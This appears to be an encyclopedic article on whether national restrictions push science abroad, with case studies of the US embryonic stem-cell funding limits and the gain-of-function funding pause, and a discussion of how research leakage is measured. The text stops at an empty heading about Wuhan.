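# Research relocation and regulatory arbitrage after national restrictions on science

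## What it means for research to relocate, and how relocation is measured

Research relocation is the physical or legal move of a researcher, project, firm or machine to another jurisdiction. Governments care about it mostly because it can undermine their own restrictions. A state may restrict a line of research because it thinks the work is dangerous or wrong, or because a rival could use the results. But national law mostly stops at the border, and opponents of such restrictions tend to predict that the work will go elsewhere. People have made this prediction about embryonic stem cells, experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, editing human embryos, satellites and encryption software, and they now make it about artificial intelligence.

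Predictions that scientists would leave were common in the United States after August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. The Daily Northwestern's *Stem cell scientists may look overseas* (2002) described researchers' fears that leading American colleagues would move to Britain, where scientists could create and even clone embryos for therapeutic use. Its example was Roger Pedersen, who had already gone. The bioethics news site BioEdge called the fear of such losses "one of the most persuasive weapons" that supporters of the research had. But *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) points out that Pedersen decided to leave before the policy existed, though he gave political uncertainty as a key reason.

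A critic who predicts that restricted research will move abroad may mean that the restriction is futile. For that to be true, the restricted work must have fallen at home and the same kind of work must have risen abroad, each compared with the level it would have reached without the restriction, and the rise must come close to matching the fall. If foreign laboratories made up only a tenth of the loss, the restriction mostly achieved its purpose.

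Critics who say that research will relocate often mean that the country will lose its talent and its lead. That claim needs much weaker evidence than the claim that the work will continue abroad, because a country can lose its lead even while the world as a whole does less of the work. The two claims are also in tension, since the more work a restriction ends, the less of it has moved abroad.

### What a restriction leaves legal

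| Kind of restriction | What it does | What stays legal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding limit | Withholds public money | The same work on other money |
| Prohibition | Makes the work itself unlawful | Other topics at home and, usually, the same work abroad |
| Licence | Forbids the work without a permit | The work, for permit holders who keep to the conditions |
| Export control | Requires a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons | Research and sales at home, with some limits on sharing knowledge with foreigners |

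The stem-cell policy of 2001 limited only federal funding. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) explain in *Growing Stem Cells* that it allowed federal grants for work on existing cell lines, refused them for new lines, and did not restrict private, state or local money. A laboratory could still derive new lines if it kept that work physically and organizationally separate from anything federally funded. Louisiana went much further and banned the use or destruction of embryos for any purpose. A scientist who wanted to derive a new line could therefore stay in Boston with non-federal funding, but would have had to leave Louisiana.

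In Britain, a statutory regulator licenses each embryo research project. Export controls instead restrict the transfer of products and technical information. A company may design, build and sell a controlled product at home, but it needs permission to ship it abroad or, under American rules, to explain certain technical details to a foreign engineer in its own office.

These kinds of restriction overlap. Federal money pays for most academic basic biomedical research in the United States, so a funding limit works much like a ban for a laboratory with no other funder. Old laws can also unintentionally restrict new science. Levine notes that a 1989 Pennsylvania statute on fetal experimentation may block the derivation of embryonic stem-cell lines, which scientists first achieved in humans in 1998. A country can also extend a prohibition to conduct outside its territory through an extraterritorial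 rule, usually based on the researcher's nationality, the source of the money or access to the country's market.

Researchers and firms can respond in more ways than staying put or leaving:

- Stop. A laboratory that lives on public grants shelves the project.
- Change topic. A group working on human embryonic cells turns to adult or mouse stem cells.
- Find other money at home. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and raised private donations for it.
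- Collaborate abroad. An American group does the part of a project that its grant allows and a partner in Israel does the rest.
- Move. Pedersen left San Francisco for the United Kingdom.
- Hire abroad. Britta Glennon found, in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, that American multinationals answered limits on skilled-worker visas by employing more people at their foreign affiliates.
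- Re-incorporate. A company shifts its legal seat to a country without the rule while most of its engineers keep their desks.
- Lose customers to foreign rivals. A satellite operator buys from a European manufacturer because the American one would need an export licence.

Some of these are regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to work, incorporate, buy or publish to fall under a less demanding rule. The satellite operator practices it just as much as the company that re-incorporates.

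### Relocation, displacement and leakage

Displacement is the growth of restricted work elsewhere because of the restriction, whether or not anyone moved. It often comes with relocation, but either can happen alone. A scientist who moves to Cambridge and takes up a different subject has relocated without displacing any restricted work. If a laboratory in Seoul hires two more people because its American competitor has stopped the restricted work, that is displacement without relocation. The difference matters in designing a rule, because a law that applies to a country's citizens abroad might cover the scientist in Cambridge, if she were still doing the restricted work, but could not cover the laboratory in Seoul.

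Leakage is the share of research suppressed in one jurisdiction that reappears in others. The idea comes from climate policy. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries acting to cut emissions, divided by the reduction inside them.

An example with invented numbers: the world runs 100 projects a year in some field, and one country runs 50 of them. That country restricts the field and its own work falls by 40%, from 50 projects to 30. If nothing else changes, the world total drops from 100 to 80, a fall of 20%. Now let a quarter of the 20 lost projects reappear abroad. Leakage is 25%, the world total is 85, and the fall is 15%. In general,

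fall in world output = country's share × domestic cut × (1 − leakage),

which here is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15.

The formula counts projects, but a government may care more about risk. The risk of a dangerous experiment depends on the laboratory, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. If each of the five projects that reappear abroad carries four times the risk of a project at home, they cancel the whole safety gain from the 20 that disappeared, even though the leakage rate is only 25%.

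Climate economists have produced a fair number of studies of carbon leakage. The systematic review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* found that forecasts of leakage are lower when the rules cover more of the world's emissions. Studies of trading systems already in operation found leakage through relocated investment and electricity trade, with mixed results for trade in goods. Climate economists can measure leakage in tonnes of emissions, but research has no common unit, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring its leakage.

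### Why a falling share proves little

The most common figure in these debates is a country's share of world output. In the same invented country, that share falls from 50% to 37.5% (30 of 80) if none of the 20 lost projects reappear anywhere, and to 30% (30 of 100) if all of them reappear abroad. The share therefore differs by only 7.5 percentage points between a restriction that succeeds completely and one that is completely futile. It can also fall without any restriction, dropping to 40% if the country stays at 50 projects while everyone else grows from 50 to 75.

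So we need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. A common way to get one is a difference-in-differences comparison. You take a similar field that nobody restricted, see how it changed over the same years, and assume that the restricted field would have changed in the same way. The gap between the two changes is the estimated effect of the rule. Here are some more invented numbers, in papers per year:

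| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted field, at home | 100 | 150 |
| Unrestricted field, abroad | 100 | 200 |
| Restricted field, at home | 100 | 90 |
| Restricted field, abroad | 100 | 215 |

The restricted field fell from 100 papers to 90 at home and rose from 100 to 215 abroad. The unrestricted field, used as the comparison, grew to 150 at home and 200 abroad. The restricted field therefore published 60 fewer papers at home than the comparison predicts and 15 more abroad, so leakage is 15 divided by 60, or 25%. The other 100 papers gained abroad reflect the growth of science in other countries.

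All of this depends on the comparison field, which Furman and colleagues say must meet three conditions: the policy must not affect it, it must have resembled the restricted field beforehand, and there must be reason to expect that the two would have stayed similar without the policy. For embryonic stem cells they chose RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but was not subject to a comparable policy. They decided against the seemingly more obvious main comparison, research on adult and animal stem cells, because scientists shut out of embryonic work could easily switch into it. That would enlarge the comparison field and make the restricted field look worse off than it was.

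The same problem arises when the damage at home is measured by comparing home with abroad, because displaced work adds to the foreign count. In the table, the ratio of home to foreign papers is 0.42 in the restricted field (90 to 215) and 0.75 in the unrestricted one (150 to 200). Comparing these ratios makes home output look 44% below normal, when the true shortfall is 40%. The extra four percentage points come from counting displaced work as further loss at home. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that, in general, when a policy's effects spill over onto the comparison group in this type of comparison, they bias the estimate in the direction opposite to the spillover.

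The choice of comparison area can change the answer to a policy question. Butts discusses the federal Empowerment Zones, an American scheme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with areas whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared them with census tracts within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the benefits spread to nearby areas outside the zones.

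The usual remedy is to remove from the comparison group everyone the policy might have affected. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) explains that removing too many discards good comparisons and statistical power, while removing too few leaves the bias in place. Butts's method requires the spillover to disappear beyond some distance, which can be geographic, economic or social. This is a demanding condition for research, because any country with good laboratories and a permissive law could receive the displaced work, so there may be few unaffected countries to compare with. An unaffected field is probably easier to find.

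### The usual measures

Publications are the easiest thing to count, but they lag behind the research. Furman and colleagues allow six months to a year between the start of a project and the paper. Counting papers by keyword gives a broad picture of a field but does little to isolate the policy's effect. Furman and colleagues instead trace papers that cite a core set of earlier discoveries. This ties the count more closely to the affected research, but it misses new approaches that do not cite those discoveries, and it would mislead if scientists changed whom they cite to avoid their funders' attention. Neither method detects work that a company or an army keeps secret.

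Author affiliations measure relocation more directly, because the address listed on a scientist's papers changes when the scientist moves. They don't show why the scientist moved, and they can't be used to track anyone who stops publishing, including scientists who join a company and continue the restricted work there. Few scientists change country in any one year, so in a small field a handful of moves can look like a trend.

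Surveys ask about reasons for moving, but they mostly record intentions. In Levine's survey of American stem-cell scientists, 35% of those he contacted gave usable answers, and people thinking of leaving may have been more likely than others to respond. Birthplace also complicates the answers, because wanting to return home is different from wanting to escape a restriction. Many of the junior scientists who named another country as their preferred destination had been born and trained outside the United States, and *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that China's appeal to researchers in America was largely limited to the Chinese diaspora. Job offers are firmer evidence than intentions, though they don't show that anyone moved. BioEdge reports that stem-cell scientists received them more often than biomedical colleagues in less controversial fields.

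Market share is the usual measure for satellites and software. It has all the faults of a national share of papers, as well as others. A foreign manufacturer may win business because it is cheaper, because its government subsidizes it, or because its product has improved. In a market with few buyers, two or three large orders can change the figure sharply in a single year, and buyers seldom publish their reasons for choosing a supplier.

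## United States limits on funding for embryonic stem cells, 2001–2009

Several studies disagree about how the 2001 American funding limit affected embryonic stem-cell science. Some found that American laboratories fell well behind foreign ones, while others found that American scientists published about the same share of the papers in this field as in comparable fields. Nobody has documented the exodus of scientists that many people predicted.

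Embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Scientists grow them as lines, each a continually dividing culture descended from one embryo. Opponents object because starting a line normally destroys the embryo. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin derived the first human lines in 1998 with money from the biotechnology company Geron. The group could not use federal grants because the Dickey Amendment, a rider Congress had attached to the health budget every year since fiscal 1996, barred spending on research that destroys embryos.

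### What federal money could pay for

In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that worked around the rider by letting grants pay for research on embryonic cells as long as someone else had paid to derive them. The NIH took applications and planned to review them on 25 April 2001, but it cancelled the meeting a few days before because the new Bush administration wanted to look at the guidelines first. The policy Bush announced on 9 August made lines derived after that date ineligible for federal funding, even if a private donor had paid for them.

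Whether Bush's policy counts as a restriction depends on what you compare it with. The NIH had made no grants under the 2000 guidelines, so his policy led to the first federal grants for work on human embryonic stem cells. But scientists had expected to use federal money to study new lines as they appeared, and the policy ruled that out. Roger Pedersen compared the policy to President Kennedy promising to go to the moon using only existing rockets.

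The existing lines were also fewer and worse than promised. Bush had spoken of more than sixty, but Levine counted only 21 approved lines five years later. All of them had been in contact with mouse cells, which complicated any future use in patients, and a study of nine of them found serious abnormalities as the cells aged. Research on human embryonic cells also received little of the federal money for stem-cell research, about $24 million of roughly $550 million in 2005, according to Furman and colleagues.

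The policy made even privately funded research on newer lines more expensive, because scientists had to keep it separate from federal projects. In Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*, Arnold Kriegstein, who directed the stem-cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco, said his researchers generally could not use buildings or equipment that the NIH had paid for. Sharing them was possible if the institute accounted for every expense, but "we decided that would be a nightmare to do", so the university had to develop new facilities.

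In July 2006, Congress passed a bill to allow federal grants for research on newer lines, and Bush vetoed it the next day. President Barack Obama lifted the date limit by executive order on 9 March 2009, and the NIH approved the first new lines that December. The Dickey Amendment stayed in force, so laboratories still needed non-federal money to derive lines from embryos.

### How far American research fell behind

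*An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) identified 1,392 articles on human embryonic stem cells published between November 1998 and the end of 2004, but only 132 of these had used or derived the cells in original research. American publication rates clearly fell behind foreign ones after 2002, but American institutions kept entering the field. Of the 74 institutions that published their first paper of this kind in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American, and Owen-Smith and McCormick found no difference in rates of entry between the United States and other countries. American papers also appeared in more frequently cited journals on average.

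Furman and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the policy. They started from 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, their comparison field, and compared how many American and foreign papers cited each set before and after 2001.

"Growing Stem Cells" (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates that American output of human embryonic stem cell research was 35–40% below the expected level overall. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003, and narrowed to 29% in 2004–2007. The lowest year was 2003, when output was only 40% of the expected level. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

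The estimate for 2001 already shows a fall of 51%, although the research for most papers published that year must have started before Bush's speech, given the delay before publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. Even that explanation leaves little time for an effect on publications, because the election was not settled until December 2000. They also accept that uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research in later years.

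Rich universities recovered best. Output at the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to the expected level, while output at other American institutions had recovered only partly by 2007. Averaged over the period, the shortfall was about 33% at the top universities and 46% elsewhere. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while the number with only American authors fell much more. These differences are roughly what we should expect from a restriction that affects only public money.

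Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a much more relaxed conclusion. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by 2010 and credited each paper to every country where an author worked. They did the same for other stem-cell research and for RNA interference, and they sorted foreign countries into those with flexible rules on embryonic cells and those with constrained ones. The shares came out as follows:

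| Share of publications | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constraints | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The United States' share of embryonic stem-cell research is the same as its share of RNA interference research and slightly higher than its share of other stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of embryonic stem-cell research in the United States, apart from a lag in the early 2000s.

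### Reconciling the two estimates

Much of the disagreement comes from the years covered. Of the 1,847 papers Vakili and colleagues found, only 42, about 2%, came from the field's first five years. American scientists could have lost half their output in 2002 and 2003 without visibly changing a share calculated over the whole decade. Furman and colleagues also found a recovery in the later years, when nearly all of these papers were published.

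The two groups also counted different things. Furman and colleagues counted papers that cite the early discoveries, which a paper can do without using embryonic cells. Fewer than a tenth of the articles Owen-Smith and McCormick found had used the cells. Counting citing papers measures how much American science built on the discoveries in any way, which may have fallen by more or less than laboratory work with the cells. Vakili and colleagues identified papers on the cells themselves. This is closer to the activity in dispute, but there were so few such papers before 2001 that it is difficult to say what share the United States would have had without the policy.

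The measured American shortfall also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research instead of RNA interference, the shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between the two fields, but switching should have made the measured shortfall larger, and it was smaller. The policy may also have hurt American research on other stem cells, since many laboratories used both kinds, and some American scientists who worked with less contentious cells reported harm from the unstable rules. Alternatively, American stem-cell research may have been falling behind for reasons unrelated to the policy, in which case the comparison with RNA interference overstates the policy's harm.

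Reading the equal 34% shares as evidence of no harm has another problem. The constrained countries mostly dropped out of embryonic research, which left more of the field to everyone else. If the United States had picked up a proportional share of the work they left, its share would have been higher than in RNA interference. We can check this by comparing the United States only with the flexible countries. For every 100 credits those countries earned, American scientists earned 63 in embryonic stem cells, 67 in other stem cells and 92 in RNA interference. The American position in embryonic stem cells therefore looks nearly a third weaker than in RNA interference, but only about 7% weaker than in other stem-cell research.

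Some of that weakness would probably have appeared without Bush's policy. Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden together produced about 17% of publications on embryonic stem cells, compared with 7% of those on other stem cells and 5% of those on RNA interference. Israeli scientists were already among the field's leaders before 2001, and one co-authored Thomson's first paper.

The evidence points to an American shortfall of uncertain size that lasted two or three years and was followed by a recovery, not to a permanent loss of the field.

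The constrained countries, which include Germany, France, Italy and Japan, did much worse. They produced 11% of embryonic stem-cell publications, compared with 25–28% in the two comparison fields. According to Vakili and colleagues, these countries typically banned research on human embryonic stem cells while permitting work on other stem cells, although the category also includes countries where cultural norms held research back. The contrast with the United States would be expected if a legal ban is harder to work around than a loss of public money. However, the countries differ in many other ways, and Vakili and colleagues had to use judgement to classify those that changed their rules during the period.

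### Whether the missing work appeared abroad

If laboratories abroad had made up most of the American loss, embryonic stem-cell research in other countries should have grown faster than the comparison field. Furman and colleagues estimated the change in embryonic research common to all countries separately from the additional decline in the United States. The common change was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This result gives no clear sign that research abroad offset most of the loss, though it doesn't rule out some displacement.

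The results differ for derivation, the step that destroys the embryo and the main focus of Bush's policy. Vakili and colleagues report the findings of Moon and Cho (2014), who separated papers on deriving new lines from papers on using them. Relative to its performance in the field as a whole, the United States did 6.12% less in derivation after the policy. Countries with flexible rules had a 5.2% greater share of derivation than of other embryonic research, and in 2002–2005 the difference was 17.8%. American scientists also collaborated with scientists in those countries disproportionately on derivation.

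Deriving new stem cell lines accounts for less than a tenth of publications in the field, so moving that work barely affects the total. The move matters a great deal if the goal is to protect embryos, because derivation destroys them. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that scientists had used or reported 70 lines by the end of 2004, 44 of which were ineligible for federal grants. But only 19 of the 132 papers they examined involved an ineligible line, and much of that research took place abroad or in international collaborations. Most published research still used the older lines, and two thirds of the papers used at least one line from Wisconsin.

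There is some evidence that other countries did more derivation because the United States did less, and some evidence of motive. In interviews by Dominique McMahon, quoted by Vakili and colleagues, several people working on regenerative medicine in each of China, India and Brazil called it a strategic field to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue embryonic research. We can't determine from such interviews how much extra research resulted, and some of these countries would have expanded their stem-cell research anyway.

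### Who moved

In Levine's survey of American stem-cell scientists in the autumn of 2005, about 34% of principal investigators said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years to study stem cells elsewhere, usually at another American institution. The figure was 21% in other biomedical fields. After allowing for age, tenure and other characteristics, Levine found that working in a state with restrictive rules raised a stem-cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

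California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) excerpts Levine's article on job offers in the previous year. Stem-cell principal investigators were 1.6 times as likely as others to have received at least one offer and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. An estimated 12% had both a domestic and a foreign offer. However, BioEdge quotes Levine's warning that respondents had reported too few international offers to support firm conclusions.

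California accounted for nearly 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists, compared with 11% of offers to other biomedical researchers. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* likewise found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem-cell scientists wanted to work, at least early in the field's development. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that, among foreign destinations, Singapore appealed more specifically to stem-cell scientists. This fits a policy explanation better than China's appeal to its diaspora does.

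When Levine asked for the single most important factor in a move, nearly 37% of principal investigators chose the strength of the network of collaborators at the new institution, and only 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. A country or state that wants to attract restricted research therefore needs more than a permissive law.

Author addresses are better evidence of what scientists did. Researchers can use MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's biomedical database, to identify authors whose titles or abstracts mention stem cells and human embryos, and to track where they moved. From 1998 to 2002, embryonic stem-cell scientists who moved to another city were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. Their rate of moving abroad rose suddenly in 2003 but fell back almost immediately, and after 2005 it tended to be lower than that of other life scientists.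 The 2003 rise was not statistically significant compared with that larger group, so it could be due to chance.

Movement to California is easier to see. The state attracted about 5% of the embryonic stem-cell scientists who moved to another city in 2003 and 12% in 2006, before the figure returned to the general average of about 7%. The increase between 2002 and 2006 was statistically significant. Scientists already in California also became less likely to leave. The timing fits Proposition 71, the state's November 2004 ballot measure that promised $3 billion for stem-cell research. Moves to California rose as moves abroad fell, so some scientists may have gone there instead of leaving the country, but the numbers are small and other explanations are possible.

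The individual cases are mixed:

- Roger Pedersen, who had decided to leave before the policy existed, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001. Infection Control Today reported at the time that many other researchers were looking for jobs abroad too.
- Arnold Kriegstein moved from Columbia University in New York to San Francisco in 2003, a year before Proposition 71 passed.
- Miodrag Stojkovic left Newcastle for Valencia in 2006. According to a reader's comment on California Stem Cell Report, citing the magazine *The Scientist*, he left partly because he felt that a colleague had taken too much credit for his team's work. Britain already had permissive rules.

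Singapore recruited British scientists as well, according to BioEdge. They too were leaving a country that allowed the research, so they are unlikely to have moved to escape a restriction.

Some universities seem to have lost staff because of state restrictions. Capitol Weekly reports that the University of Michigan's stem-cell center lost several researchers after the state passed laws limiting the research. Those researchers could move to a state with permissive laws without leaving the country, an option that scientists in Germany or Italy did not have.

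### What replaced the federal money

The states began promising money within a few years, but it took much longer to reach laboratories. Levine and Furman and colleagues give most of these dates:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| August 2001 | Bush limits federal grants to existing lines |
| June 2004 | New Jersey becomes the first state to commit public money |
| November 2004 | California voters approve Proposition 71 by 59% to 41% |
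| 2005 | The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, starts to distribute nearly $1.8 million in grants |
| December 2005 | New Jersey awards the first state grants, worth $5 million in total |
| April 2006 | California awards its first $12.1 million and Illinois awards $10 million |
| August 2006 | California announces a second round of $151.5 million |
| March 2009 | Obama lifts the date limit on federal grants |

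Proposition 71 called for about $300 million a year over ten years, more than twelve times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, although the state money could also support other stem-cell work. California planned to raise the money by selling bonds, but lawsuits delayed the sale. The second round of funding became possible only after Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered a $150 million loan from the state in July 2006, the day after Bush's veto. The first large payments from the most generous replacement for federal funding therefore came nearly five years after the federal restriction.

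State money can't explain the start of the American recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004, because New Jersey did not award its first grants until the end of 2005. Harvard's new institute can't explain it either, since it made its first grants in 2005. More likely explanations are older private funds, foreign collaborators and federal grants, which paid for research on the approved lines that most scientists were using anyway.

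Private donors could move faster than the states. Kriegstein's university had received $5 million from Andy Grove, a co-founder of Intel, and $16 million from Ray Dolby, the founder of Dolby Labs. By 2006 the Harvard institute had about $50 million in donor support. Furman and colleagues estimate that private money for embryonic research roughly matched public money in the years after the policy, but nobody kept full records. These gifts went mainly to famous universities, which helps explain why the top institutions recovered first.

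State money had more influence later. Vakili and colleagues divided the states into those that started funding in 2005–2006, those that started in 2007–2008 and those that never did. Publication trends were similar in all three groups until about 2007. Output then rose sharply in the early-funding states and fell in the states that never funded the research. The later-funding states fell behind at first and recovered once their funding began. California eventually produced 30% of American publications on embryonic stem cells and Massachusetts 12%. Both already had strong life-science research, but that alone wouldn't explain why the trends diverged when they did.

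By 2007 the states were providing $250 million for embryonic stem-cell research, according to Vakili and colleagues. The NIH spent $88 million on it in fiscal 2008. However, Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the approved state funding had turned into research grants by 2007. The federal restriction still helped to create state funding that was potentially much larger than the NIH funding it limited.

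Americans could also get around the limits by collaborating with foreign scientists, which let them take part in work on new lines without emigrating. Almost 30% of American publications on human embryonic stem cells had an author in another country. Vakili and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2010 Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. These collaborations took time and effort because only a handful of foreign groups had the necessary skills in 2001 and the partners had to understand each other's rules.

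### What happened to companies

Much less is known about companies. Under 3% of stem-cell researchers in MEDLINE gave a commercial address between 1998 and 2008, so studies of published papers barely cover companies.

The most detailed evidence comes from Huang and Jong's *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (2014). They tracked projects to develop cell therapies, which are treatments made from living cells, as companies moved them into preclinical or clinical testing. American companies started 26 projects in 2002 and foreign companies started five. In 2005, American companies started ten and foreign companies started 24. American companies regained the lead in 2006, which Huang and Jong connect with state funding. In *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (2019), they interpret the changes in federal policy as a source of uncertainty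 that affected which projects companies started and dropped.

They also found that projects started in 2001–2003 failed more often at American companies (92%) than at foreign ones (85%). With 52 American projects and 27 foreign ones, the difference amounts to about four American failures. It was strongly significant only in the version of their analysis with the most control variables.

Huang and Jong's data provide better reasons to doubt that the federal policy caused the change in new projects. They cover all cell therapies, and about 43% of the projects used the patient's own cells, which the embryo policy did not affect. The longer trend doesn't fit well either. American companies started 68% of the projects in 1997–2000 and 66% in 2001–2003, just after the restriction. Their share fell to 50% in 2004–2008 and 40% in 2009–2011, when state money was available and Obama had lifted the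 limit. A general expansion of the industry outside the United States would explain this pattern more easily.

Huang and Jong counted where companies started projects but did not track whether any company moved. The policy limited only federal grants, so an American company had little legal reason to leave. Geron, which had paid for Thomson's original work, kept funding his research in Wisconsin after 2001.

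## The United States pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017, and the 2026 prohibition

In October 2014 the United States government stopped releasing new money for experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Like Bush's stem-cell policy, the pause restricted only federal funding, but it was far smaller. It affected about twenty projects, seven of which the government later exempted. There is little evidence that it led researchers or projects to move abroad. A federal policy of July 2026 goes much further. It ends federal funding for dangerous work of this kind on any pathogen, in any country, and requires universities to report similar work they do with private money.

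Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. Debate over experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous intensified in 2011, when one group in the United States and another in the Netherlands altered bird flu viruses so that they spread more easily. Supporters say such work shows which mutations to look for in wild viruses and helps choose vaccine targets. Critics say the benefits are unclear and a laboratory leak could be catastrophic.

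### What the government paused

Scientists working on H5N1 bird flu had already voluntarily stopped gain-of-function experiments in 2012–2013. The White House announced a funding pause in October 2014, after a series of safety failures at federal laboratories that year, including forgotten smallpox vials found on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) applied the pause to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make an influenza, SARS or MERS virus cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. The pause covered all influenza viruses, not only the deadliest. It excluded computer modelling, work on isolated genes, and most surveillance and testing of natural viruses. An influenza laboratory could therefore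 lose funding for one experiment and continue the rest of its research.

The pause was stricter for some researchers than others, depending on how their work was funded. Agencies released no new funding for the affected experiments and ordered contractors to stop, but they only asked scientists who already held grants to pause voluntarily, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-264* also notes. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a Congressional Research Service note, reports that the White House and HHS also encouraged scientists with no federal money for the work to stop until the government had addressed the risks and benefits more fully. A privately funded laboratory could legally have continued throughout the pause.

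The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project by certifying in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

HHS expected the review to take 12 months, but it took more than three years. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance that let agencies lift the pause once they had a suitable review process. HHS adopted one that December, and the NIH lifted the pause.

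### How many projects it affected

The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might include affected experiments. Shea reports the same number, describing letters to at least 14 institutions operating under 18 grants or contracts. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also gives 18 and adds that seven of the projects received exemptions.

Press accounts put the number of affected studies at 21, while HHS counted 18. HHS warned in November 2014 that its count could change because NIH staff were still reviewing the experiments with each investigator, so 21 may be a later count. The units may also differ, since one grant can pay for several studies. Either way, the pause affected about twenty pieces of work, and exemptions reduced the original 18 to 11.

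The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the NIH that paid for most of this research, issued 1,008 grants in fiscal 2013, and eighteen is less than 2% of that number.

### Whether people or projects moved

In November 2014, Shea listed three possible harms: delayed results, researchers leaving the topic for lack of money, and research moving to countries with fewer restrictions. Researchers' own accounts contain considerable evidence that people left the topic, but very little that they left the country.

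The fullest accounts come from a 2023 New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald. Troy Sutton had just finished bird flu studies at the University of Maryland when the pause began, and he told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed, and in 2017 opened a laboratory at Pennsylvania State University. The next year he proposed infecting ferrets with a mutated bird flu virus to find out how close the wild virus was to spreading easily between people. Expert reviewers recommended the project for funding. In February 2020 the government's new gain-of-function committee told him it was satisfied, apart from a few points he needed to clarify. That summer, according to Sutton, an NIH official told him the agency would not pay for the ferret studies and mentioned the controversy in the news. The NIH said the proposal had needed additional reviews and had arrived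 near the busy end of its fiscal year. In 2021 he received funding for a safer version that used a weakened virus and no live animals, and he has since stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments.

Nearly two dozen virologists described a similar retreat across the profession. Some had stopped proposing sensitive work because research plans were stuck in government reviews. Anice Lowen of Emory University said scientists were backing away from some lines of research merely because they expected delays and paperwork.

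These accounts mostly concern the review system that replaced the pause and the politics of covid-19, so they provide little evidence about what scientists did between 2014 and 2017. They do suggest that many virologists change the experiment when this kind of money becomes hard to get. Some scientists also said that the scrutiny was driving research to nations with weaker biosafety, but the article gives no example of a person or project that moved.

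American politics has reduced virus research abroad in at least one case. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development cancelled a $125 million programme to collect unknown animal viruses with partner laboratories around the world, after two senior Republican senators demanded that it stop. The scientists had not proposed any gain-of-function experiments. Pablo Tsukayama, a microbiologist in Peru, had to dismiss four scientists and shelve plans to buy safety equipment. When foreign laboratories depend on American money, withdrawing it can shrink research abroad as well as in the United States, making leakage negative.

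### Why the pause is hard to measure

The methods economists used to study stem cell research would work poorly here because the numbers are so small. Suppose the paused experiments would have produced two papers a year for each of the 11 projects left after exemptions, or 66 papers over three years. If a quarter of them reappeared abroad, foreign laboratories would have gained 16 or 17 papers, spread over several countries and years. One productive new group in Rotterdam or Beijing could publish that many for reasons unrelated to the pause.

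Papers on experiments covered by the pause are also hard to identify. Coverage depended on what officials expected to happen, which we can't determine by searching titles and abstracts. Paused and permitted work involved the same viruses, sometimes in the same laboratory. Since grant holders could legally continue, we also can't assume that all 11 projects stopped.

The years before the pause make a poor baseline. Bird flu researchers had halted the same kind of experiment in 2012–2013, so output in 2014 may already have been below normal. Because of publication lag, some papers from 2015 also describe experiments finished before the pause.

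Tracing what each recipient of the NIH's letters did next would probably be more informative, and it is manageable with about 14 institutions.

Few of the affected researchers are likely to have moved abroad. HHS had told them to expect a delay of about a year. Work on dangerous viruses needs a high-containment laboratory with filtered air and trained staff, and finding a place in one abroad could easily take longer than that. Many could also continue other research at home.

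### The claim that the pause sent work to Wuhan

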